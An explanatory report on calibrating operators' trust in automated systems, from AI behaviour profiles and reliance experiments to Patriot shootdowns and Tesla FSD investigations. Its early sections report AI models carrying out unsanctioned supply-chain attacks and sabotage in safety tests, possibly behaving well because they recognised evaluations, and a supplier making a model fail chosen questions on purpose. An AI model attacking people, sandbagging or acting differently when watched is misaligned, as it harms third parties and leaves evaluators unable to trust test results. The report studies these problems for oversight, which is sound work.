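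### When the developer updates the machine

AISI's publications from 2026 suggest how quickly profiles of AI models go out of date. It published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring and of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Mythos 5 in July. A company that spent three months profiling one of these models might have finished just as the next one came out.

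A profile of an earlier model can't show whether a later one will behave better or worse. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Among Anthropic's models, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.7 did not seem to share Mythos Preview's problems. More capable models don't necessarily behave better, and ability scores don't measure behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same battery of rated items in work on measuring propensities, or what a system tends to do.

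Prunty and colleagues suggest that an organisation can describe its tasks once and re-profile only the model after each release, because the demands of a job change far more slowly than AI models do.

### When a system recognises a test

Being tested is a condition that every row of a profile shares. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, testing it in more types of weather or running more trials won't reveal the difference. Suppose an agent breaks no rules in 300 trials. By the rule of thumb for perfect records, its true rate of rule-breaking could be as high as 1 per cent. But in practice nobody knows how many of the trials it recognised as tests. If it recognised 270, only the other 30 are evidence about real use, and the rate there could be as high as 10 per cent.

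AISI found that an open-source agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and reconstructed some of its recent research, despite precautions. In its April tests, AISI could not rule out that models had behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during a cybersecurity test, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations to find out why the model attacked. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though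 the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the model's briefing to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The evidence therefore doesn't support dismissing the attacks as an artefact of testing on the grounds that the model may spare people it believes are real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

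Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they were better trained or recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to a customer's office if it came from training, but might not if the models recognised the test.

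The test also differed from ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. A customer therefore can't use the frequency of attacks in the simulations as a forecast for her own system.

A system can also mistake real conditions for a test. Anthropic found four incidents in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

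Testers can try to make their scenarios harder to distinguish from real use, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes. This helps only until the next model gets better at spotting the difference. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest supplier could also use the demand scales to choose which questions its model should fail, producing a believable profile that understates the model's abilities.

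### Refusing unfamiliar work

A machine that detects inputs unlike those in its tests can stop or hand over to a person. The shuttle's software could compare each camera image with the test images and call the supervisor when snow first appears. A company using demand scores could flag any task whose combination of reading and arithmetic levels appeared in no test item. Both methods detect only the differences they measure, so the shuttle's software may classify a scooter in bright sunshine as ordinary.

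Someone also has to make sure that a warning leads to action, which the makers of the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot failed to do.

Another option is to block work that the system will probably get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which a small language model, trained to predict a larger one's mistakes, blocked nearly half of them in advance. Suppose a system would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter blocks 100 of those along with 100 that the system would have got right. The system then gets 100 of the remaining 800 wrong, so its error rate falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent, but people have to answer the 200 blocked questions themselves. The Princeton tests showed that an agent's own stated confidence would often make a poor filter.

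Having a machine refuse to operate when it predicts failure protects least in unfamiliar conditions, where protection matters most, because the predictions are less accurate there. Refusal also requires a safe way to stop. A shuttle can brake and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a pilot who has to take over without warning faces the problem that Bainbridge described.

### Monitoring, retesting and expiry dates

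Monitoring in use can catch drift that the filters missed, though often slowly. Suppose the shuttle's supervisor checks 100 randomly chosen clear-weather decisions a week, and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. She expects two errors a week instead of one, which looks like ordinary bad luck. If she waits nine weeks, until she has 900 checks, and raises the alarm at 15 or more errors, she will catch the change about four times in five, and she will raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. Checking more decisions each week or collecting reports from several airports shortens the delay.

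Software can search far more records than a person can. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned its test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as bad. But the scan looked for a kind of problem Anthropic already knew about, and a model from the same family reviewed the transcripts.

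After an update, the surest way to check a profile is to test again, and researchers are finding ways to do this with fewer test items. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the demand scales to choose a small but varied sample of items. With 0.25 per cent of the items in a large group of benchmarks, it predicted models' overall scores with an average error of 3.2 per cent. With an error that large, a rise in failures from 1 to 4 per cent could go unnoticed, and an overall score doesn't show which conditions got worse. Such a sample is better used as a first check, followed by a full retest if the score changes or the job is dangerous.

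A profile should state when it expires. It should lapse immediately if the model is updated, its tools change or a new kind of user starts using it, and it should also have a fixed expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed. If a developer replaces its model every ten weeks and retesting takes four, operators who switch on the day of release will have no valid profile 40 per cent of the time. They can avoid this by staying on the old version until retesting is finished, if the developer still offers it.

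## Do operators rely on a machine better when given its profile?

Operators sometimes rely on a machine better when given its profile. In the most direct test, people who saw the machine's record for the kind of case in front of them did better on two of three tasks than people working without the machine. Overall, they did not do measurably better than people who had the machine but not the record. Other researchers have shown operators a machine's confidence in each answer, the reasons for the answer, or a warning when the operators seem to be relying on it wrongly. These methods often change how much people rely on a machine, but are less good at helping them tell which answers to doubt.

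### Reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 online workers one of three jobs: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite photographs or identifying birds. In each job, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer, and a third saw the answer and, on certain items, a message about how accurate the AI was on items of that kind. The researchers call this message a behaviour description, and it amounts to one row of a behaviour profile, shown when the operator needs it.

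The AI was a mock-up whose mistakes the researchers had planned. Each person labelled 30 items. The AI got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one weak spot and one of five in another. For the reviews, the weak spots were texts under 50 words and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90 per cent accurate. It was right on only 73 per cent of these 30 items, because the researchers included an unrealistically large share of weak-spot items to keep the test short.

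The table shows how people who saw the messages did.

| Task | Gain over people working alone | Better than both the people alone and the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 14 points | No, still below the AI's 73% |
| Satellite images | None detectable | No, people alone already scored about 90% |
| Birds | 8 points | Yes |

Cabrera and colleagues found that the messages helped in two ways. One was that people corrected mistakes they would otherwise have accepted. This was clearest with the woodpeckers, where people who saw the AI's answers without messages did worse than people working alone, and the messages undid that harm.

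People also seemed to rely on the AI more where no message appeared, which is where it was most accurate. An operator who knows where a machine tends to fail has less reason to doubt it elsewhere. The evidence for this is weak, though. On the ordinary reviews, the published intervals imply that people with the AI alone beat unaided people by about 13 points, and people who also had the messages beat unaided people by about 20. On the ordinary satellite images, the messages added about one point. Neither gain from the messages is statistically reliable. Groups of 25 were too small to detect an overall gain of less than about 8 points, and the messages did not improve on the AI alone by more than that in any task.

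Afterwards, people rated how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and how likely they were to use it again. The messages made no significant difference to any of these ratings. This isn't very surprising, because a profile should change where people trust a machine, and one overall question can't measure that. For example, the two warehouse guards, Martin and Ruth, would both have given the camera 84.

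### When a message is no use

A message about a machine's weak spot can help only if the operator would otherwise have missed the mistake and can give a better answer once she knows about it. The satellite task did not meet the first condition, because people who were right 90 per cent of the time noticed the AI's mistakes without help.

Cabrera and colleagues think the AI's profile didn't help in the review task because people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and those working alone were right only 56 per cent of the time.

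But they didn't need to be good at it, because a review is either real or fake and they could have reversed the AI's answer in its weak spots. Someone who did that in both weak spots and accepted the AI's answer on the ordinary reviews would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87 per cent. People who saw the messages scored about 70 per cent. They may have read "20% accurate" as a sign that the AI was no help, although reversing its answer would have been right 80 per cent of the time. A message recommending the opposite answer might have worked better. The messages in the bird task came close to that by stating which two species the AI confused.

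People also got better at using the messages. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per item in the review task, or about 18 points over the session, and by about half as much in the bird task. People with the AI but no messages did not reliably improve. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a 30-item test understates how much a profile could help someone who uses the machine every day.

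### Failures that are easy to learn

The weak spots of some machines are easier to learn than those of others. Computer scientists call the line between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Cabrera and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, which found that people work best with systems whose error boundaries are predictable and simple to state.

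Predictability matters because an operator who knows where most mistakes occur can catch them with few checks, as with the shuttle detector that failed mainly in fog.

Simplicity matters because the operator has to apply the rule while she works. If a detector failed only on low objects in fog within an hour of rain, she might need to make very few checks, but she would have to remember the rule and recognise all three conditions in time. A slightly less precise rule, such as "check everything in fog", would probably catch more mistakes in practice.

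Cabrera and colleagues similarly concluded that behaviour descriptions should be short, give operators something they can act on, and cover only failures that are common or serious. They based the last point on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore messages that appear all the time. They also cite Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people became worse at detecting a model's errors when they saw more of its workings, probably because of information overload.

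Testers and operators need different amounts of detail about a machine. A tester needs many rows to find out where it fails, and the shuttle's 180 combinations of weather, light, speed and object were not too many for that. An operator given all 180 would probably do worse than one given only the three that matter most. The full profile is better kept as a reference from which somebody picks those few lines for operators.

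In 2021, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues proposed teaching people with examples instead. As Cabrera and colleagues describe it, the method finds groups of similar cases around a model's failures and uses them to test a person's understanding of when the model goes wrong. Developers don't have to discover and describe each weakness, so examples can cover weaknesses that written descriptions miss. But the cases a computer groups together may have no obvious name, which makes the weakness harder to remember.

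Developers could also fix the weak spots, but this is often difficult because retraining a model to correct one failure can cause others, and the data needed may be expensive or scarce. An update can also make things worse for experienced users, who keep checking the old weak spots and miss the new ones. Sending a short list of changes with each new version would partly solve this problem.

### Confidence shown case by case

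A profile describes how a machine performs on different kinds of case, so it can't separate good answers from bad ones within one kind. A display of the machine's confidence can, if that confidence tends to be higher when the machine is right. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested such a display on pilots in 2006, and according to Wischnewski and colleagues, updating the system's stated reliability as it changed improved the pilots' trust calibration more than a fixed figure did. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing people a model's confidence in each prediction also helped them calibrate their trust, but explaining individual predictions did not.

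Other results in the survey are less encouraging. In one study, showing the probability the model gave to each possible answer did not help people judge whether the system was trustworthy. In another, uncertainty displays increased people's workload. In some cases, people over-trusted the machine when the uncertainty cues were unreliable. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that operators must also decide whether to trust a cue added to calibrate their trust.

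A false reliability figure may do less damage where people can see how the machine performs. In one of the surveyed studies, people given wrong information about a system's reliability soon disregarded it in favour of what they observed. But this depends on seeing enough failures, so an operator whose machine fails once in 1,000 uses could believe a wrong profile for years.

A confidence figure also doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, distinguishes noise in patients' measurements from gaps in the evidence, such as missed visits or too few atypical patients in the training data. Clinicians typically receive only a category or a score. A doctor who knew the uncertainty came from a missing scan could order one, but if it came from noisy measurements, she might have to accept it.

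### Prompts for people who rely on the machine at the wrong time

Operators can ignore a display that is always visible, as the Royal Majesty's officers ignored the letters SOL and DR. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested an alternative with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time for the first six checkpoints, then 50 per cent after a thunderstorm began. Participants who examined the pictures themselves were still right about 86 per cent of the time. An on-screen gauge showed the drone's reliability throughout.

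The gauge had little effect. People who had only the gauge inspected 15 per cent of checkpoints by hand before the storm and 22 per cent during it, a difference that chance could explain. Other groups also received a prompt if they chose the drone at least twice in three checkpoints during the storm. The most effective prompt was the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea", which raised manual inspection to 63 per cent. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes each raised it to between 37 and 42 per cent.

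Manual inspection at 63 per cent should produce an accuracy of

0.63 × 86 + 0.37 × 50 ≈ 73 per cent,

and the group that saw the sentence scored 72, compared with 60 for the group with only the gauge. The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, although the group that saw the sentence was significantly better at telling potholes from clear road. Even that group would have done better to inspect every checkpoint by hand during the storm.

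Time pressure may explain part of this. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds, but the limit was 510. They also excluded 78 of the 194 participants, who flew the drone off course and didn't finish enough checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, largely removed both problems. They gave 70 people 20 minutes for 24 checkpoints, and the average person needed nine minutes. The table shows the share of checkpoints people inspected by hand as the weather changed. The drone was right 88 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in storms.

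| | First eight checkpoints | Next eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good, storm, good** | | | |
| Gauge only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Gauge and prompts | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| **Storm, good, storm** | | | |
| Gauge only | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Gauge and prompts | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People who received prompts went back to using the drone when the weather cleared, so the prompts hadn't simply taught them to distrust it. By the last storm, people with only the gauge had mostly learned to inspect by hand too. The prompts therefore seem to speed up learning that can happen without them, at least when a machine gets so much worse that its failures are hard to miss.

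Neither experiment measured trust directly. A participant who switched to manual inspection may have trusted the drone less, or may merely have worked out which choice the software was designed to encourage. The prompt appeared only after each choice, so it could affect only later ones. In the first experiment, only 7 per cent of the group that saw the sentence still triggered it at the fifteenth checkpoint, so people did carry something over from one choice to the next.

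The software could time its prompts because the researchers had programmed the storm. A real system would need the success rates of both the machine and the operator in the current conditions. A behaviour profile could supply the machine's rate, and practice trials could supply the operator's. In conditions the profile doesn't cover, the software might not prompt, and the operator might find the lack of a prompt reassuring.

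Later researchers have tried to time the information more precisely. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides when to show an operator the machine's confidence based on predictions of how likely she is to rely on the machine. She then has less to monitor than with a constant display, which can add to her workload.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words in chatbot answers

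Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of helping people use a chatbot's advice. They asked 400 people two hard LSAT questions and had them estimate the number of beans in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made sure the LSAT advice was wrong about half the time.

A control group saw ordinary advice. Other groups saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed and only the reasoning left. The table covers only the LSAT questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

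| | Took right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more of the right advice, though that could be chance. If that effect is real, they mostly made people more sceptical of all the advice.

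Whether general scepticism helps depends on how often the chatbot is right. When half of the advice was right, highlighting raised the share of good decisions from 55 to 57 per cent. If the advice had been right in nine out of ten disagreements and people had reacted to it in the same way, highlighting would have lowered the share from 64 to 53 per cent. Such a warning can therefore do harm when the chatbot is good, and chatbots have improved a great deal since this experiment.

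The reminder to verify was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of taking right advice to taking wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. But Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so one significant result at the usual threshold is weak evidence. The same reminder also appeared with both good and bad advice, so it can't have shown people which advice to doubt. At most it made them think harder, and the researchers acknowledge that users may learn to ignore it.

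None of the changes improved people's use of the advice about the jars. When the researchers left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent, perhaps because doing the sum seemed like too much trouble. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one.

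A more basic weakness of highlighting is that it marks words the model was uncertain about choosing, and a model can be uncertain between two synonyms while being confident in a wrong conclusion. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without any sign that they got better at finding its errors. Bo and colleagues, by contrast, observed scepticism. Readers may assume the unmarked words are correct, much as operators assume all is well when an alarm is silent, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

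Marks on the relationships the AI asserted, rather than on single words, had a different drawback. People who saw them clicked on fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the warning as a substitute for checking the answer.

### Explanations when the machine is wrong

Several studies have found that explanations make people more likely to follow a machine even when it is wrong, although in principle an explanation lets an operator catch a mistake by spotting bad reasoning. To find out why, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 volunteers to think aloud as they guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, or guessed someone's job from an online biography.

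The volunteers first answered alone and then with an AI's help. For half the items, the explanation showed how strongly each fact or word had counted towards the AI's answer. For the other half, it showed two similar people from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. On the chosen items, the AI alone was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

| | No AI | AI with weighted facts | AI with two similar cases |
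|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Biographies | 60% | 64% | 71% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw weighted facts were 23 or 24 points less accurate than they had been on their own, while people who saw similar cases were about as accurate as before. Weighted facts seem to have interrupted people's own judgement. One volunteer complained that the highlighted words in the biographies made them "think less", and others who couldn't make sense of the weights went along with the AI.

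The similar cases worked partly because they were a tiny behaviour profile, a record of two results on cases like the present one. According to the published counts, the AI had been wrong about both similar people in 23 of the 208 decisions. It was wrong about the present person in all 23, and the volunteers gave the right answer in 20 of them. But in 33 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had been right about both similar people. That clean record was falsely reassuring, as a clean record on a few trials often is, and the volunteers were right in only 9 of the 33.

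Chen and colleagues call these numbers exploratory. Most of the volunteers had machine learning experience, and the researchers deliberately chose many items that the AI got wrong. Another study they cite found that examples helped appropriate reliance less than weighted facts did, though that study chose its examples differently.

Explanations may also fail because checking them is too much work. Chen and colleagues describe research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the machine. People face the same trade-off when deciding whether to check an output, and an explanation helps only if it makes the check easier or more likely to find a mistake. Designers can instead force people to think, for example by slowing them down. Buçinca and colleagues found that this improved reliance, but people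 liked the system less.

### What the surveyed experiments tried and measured

Wischnewski and colleagues sorted the interventions in their 96 papers by when the operator receives them.

| When | Intervention | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Information about what the machine can and can't do | Mostly helpful |
| During use | Confidence, uncertainty and reliability displays | Often helpful, sometimes at the cost of more work |
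| During use | Explanations | Mixed |
| During use | Prompts that respond to the user's behaviour | Better than constant displays, but few studies |
| After use | Feedback on the user's or machine's performance | Helpful in some studies, no effect in another |

A study by Khastgir and colleagues is the closest of these to giving operators a profile before they start. The researchers told people what an automated car could and couldn't do. Trust rose whether the car was highly capable or not, and accidents fell with the less capable one. The fall in accidents is much better evidence that people had learned when to take over than the rise in trust is.

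Other researchers tried to restore trust after a failure by having a machine apologise, promise to do better or explain what went wrong. The results conflict, and one study found that these responses improved people's view of a robot's honesty and goodwill but not of its abilities. An apology gives no information about how often the machine will fail, so if it restores trust while the fault remains, the operator's trust becomes less well calibrated.

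Most of the papers tested only whether people trusted a more reliable machine more than a less reliable one, and some used correlations between trust and reliability. Neither method shows whether people trust a machine too much or too little. Only 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one of these, people could inspect pictures for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave them to an aid, and the researchers calculated how many they should have left to it. This shows whether someone relied on the aid too much or too little, but not necessarily whether they trusted it too much, because they may have handed over extra pictures to save effort. "Helpful" in the table therefore often means that an intervention moved trust in the right direction, and seldom that trust ended up matching the machine's reliability.

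The studies also covered a narrow range of people and settings. Only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts, and only two papers concerned medicine, partly because many medical studies aimed to raise trust whether or not the system deserved it. The survey covers work up to November 2022 and includes no field studies.

In *Missing Pieces* (2024), researchers gave gig drivers a tool that recommends a work schedule and estimates its earnings. They varied how the tool presented the uncertainty in its estimates and measured the drivers' trust repeatedly. A driver who follows a bad estimate can lose a day's pay, so she has much more reason to notice errors than an online worker paid $2 to label 30 pictures.

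## How do training, organisations and law affect operators' trust?

Armies, airlines, manufacturers and regulators, rather than operators, usually choose a machine's settings, training course and rulebook. Their choices can lead a crew to trust the machine too much before using it. Two American air defence systems show this well, because they work alike but belong to services with different habits.

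### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to destroy them. Kahn and colleagues compared the two systems' controls and found that they closely correspond. On either system, operators can identify each radar track by hand, let the computer pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire by itself unless somebody stops it.

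In 2002, Army guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. Training relied heavily on rote drills. The Navy put more people between the radar and the missile in its Aegis system. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned them that the equipment that asks an aircraft to identify itself might be faulty.

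Such scepticism doesn't always lead to restraint. The same manual told sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no proper reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would then be in danger even if the crew knew that transponders break.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Its designers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches the lower sky, where tracks are more numerous and ambiguous, and the early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Critics disputed how well it had worked, but the Army came out of the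 war very confident in it, then cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the likely result. Twelve years later, an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence of how reliably Patriot could identify friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, most of the system's alarms can be false even if it rarely misidentifies one, as with any alarm for a rare danger.

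### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. About ten days after the first shootdown, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the computer was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and instead guided it to a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

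Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which he considered hindsight. Over-trust explains the first shootdown better than the second. A director who knew exactly how often Patriot misidentified targets could still have given that order, because the mistake was about what the order would do.

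Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to engage a misidentified track. Requiring a human decision gives little protection if the human has learned to approve whatever the computer proposes. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask. The Army had gone from misuse to something close to disuse in less than two weeks. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

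The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight to the decision to fire. But according to Hawley in 2017, it had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators on before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He recommends that crews build trust gradually and separately for each kind of situation, by practising on hard cases that show them when the system needs more scrutiny.

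### Was the software to blame?

*Machine Failing* traces the shootdowns to how the Army bought Patriot's software years earlier. Under the "waterfall" method, a customer fixes the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Hawley recalls testing an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

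The evidence for this explanation is strongest in the Tornado case. Patriot's friend-or-foe identification had performed poorly in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but developers didn't correct this and the Army didn't cover it in operators' training. The false track in the F-18 case was harder to foresee because it arose when several radars close together tracked the same aircraft.

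Patriot had suffered from the same gap between developers and users in 1991. A timing error made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long. A Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The soldiers who depended on the system had no way to know that the time since its last restart affected how well it worked.

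*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews could not have done much in 2003, given how little time and information they had. But a crew that knew about the anti-radiation fault could have decided in advance how to treat such a track, and commanders could have chosen a different default. The software and training explanations overlap because testers had found when operators should trust the machine less, but the Army changed neither the software nor the course to reflect this. Hawley also blames both the software and the training.

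The contrasting case in *Machine Failing* is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which the US Air Force planned with software that its own programmers had developed in repeated rounds with users. The software coped with a 17-day airlift of more than 120,000 people, though it sometimes went down and needed patches. One success with scheduling software is weak evidence about weapons, which have to identify a target within seconds.

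### What went wrong on the Vincennes

The Navy's preference for human decisions didn't prevent a worse disaster. In 1988, while fighting Iranian ships, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They interpret this as a bias against automation under extreme stress.

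*Machine Failing* describes another possible explanation, in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and matched the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received true information about the wrong aircraft and been misled because they trusted the system. Alternatively, they may have mistaken the airliner's falling range for its altitude. Distrust, misplaced trust and a misread display would each have produced the same report that the aircraft was descending.

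The comparison between the services can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because it rests on a few accidents, with no count of how many decisions each service got right. The 1991 manual also came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

### Cockpits by Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft designers have to decide whether the pilot or the computer has final authority when they disagree. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that stop a pilot from making manoeuvres that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. On Boeing aircraft the limits are soft, so the computer warns and resists but the pilot can still exceed them. Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach can be safe when a manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

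A pilot can rely on Airbus's automatic protections to catch a mistake, but needs to know when they are off. In 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 inconsistent over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic stall protection, which depended on those readings, stopped working. The crew then stalled the aircraft and didn't recognise the stall, despite a stall warning among many other alerts. Because Airbus's protections make stalls rare, the pilots had probably had little practice with stalls.

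Boeing pilots expect to have final control of the aircraft, but the 737 Max had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down on its own to prevent a stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it to them well. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots had not responded to MCAS's unintended activation as Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger.

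The Max pilots' trust came from long experience with earlier 737s, and a software change had made part of that experience out of date. Manufacturers that depart from their usual design philosophy therefore have to tell existing pilots about the change, because those pilots are less likely than newcomers to look for a difference.

### Advertised and actual ability in Tesla's cars

Airline pilots have to pass exams, but drivers often learn what an assistance system does by using it. The system can also gain new abilities overnight, described in a page of notes that drivers don't have to read. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems, even less capable ones. Advertising can raise trust before a driver has used a system.

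Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 16 December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading and illegal (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the second name. It avoided a suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

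Federal regulators have concentrated on what the cars do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older system, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars through a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate. In October 2025 it opened a separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD engaged.

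The FSD investigation most relevant to calibration concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla's system relies on cameras alone and is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

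On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles these cars drove in fog with FSD on. The true number of crashes may also be higher. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, and a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office says that Tesla receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communications.

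In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). This information would form part of a behaviour profile. The agency also asked for the miles driven each month in each mode, and for Tesla's assessment of how well consumers understand what the system can do in poor visibility.

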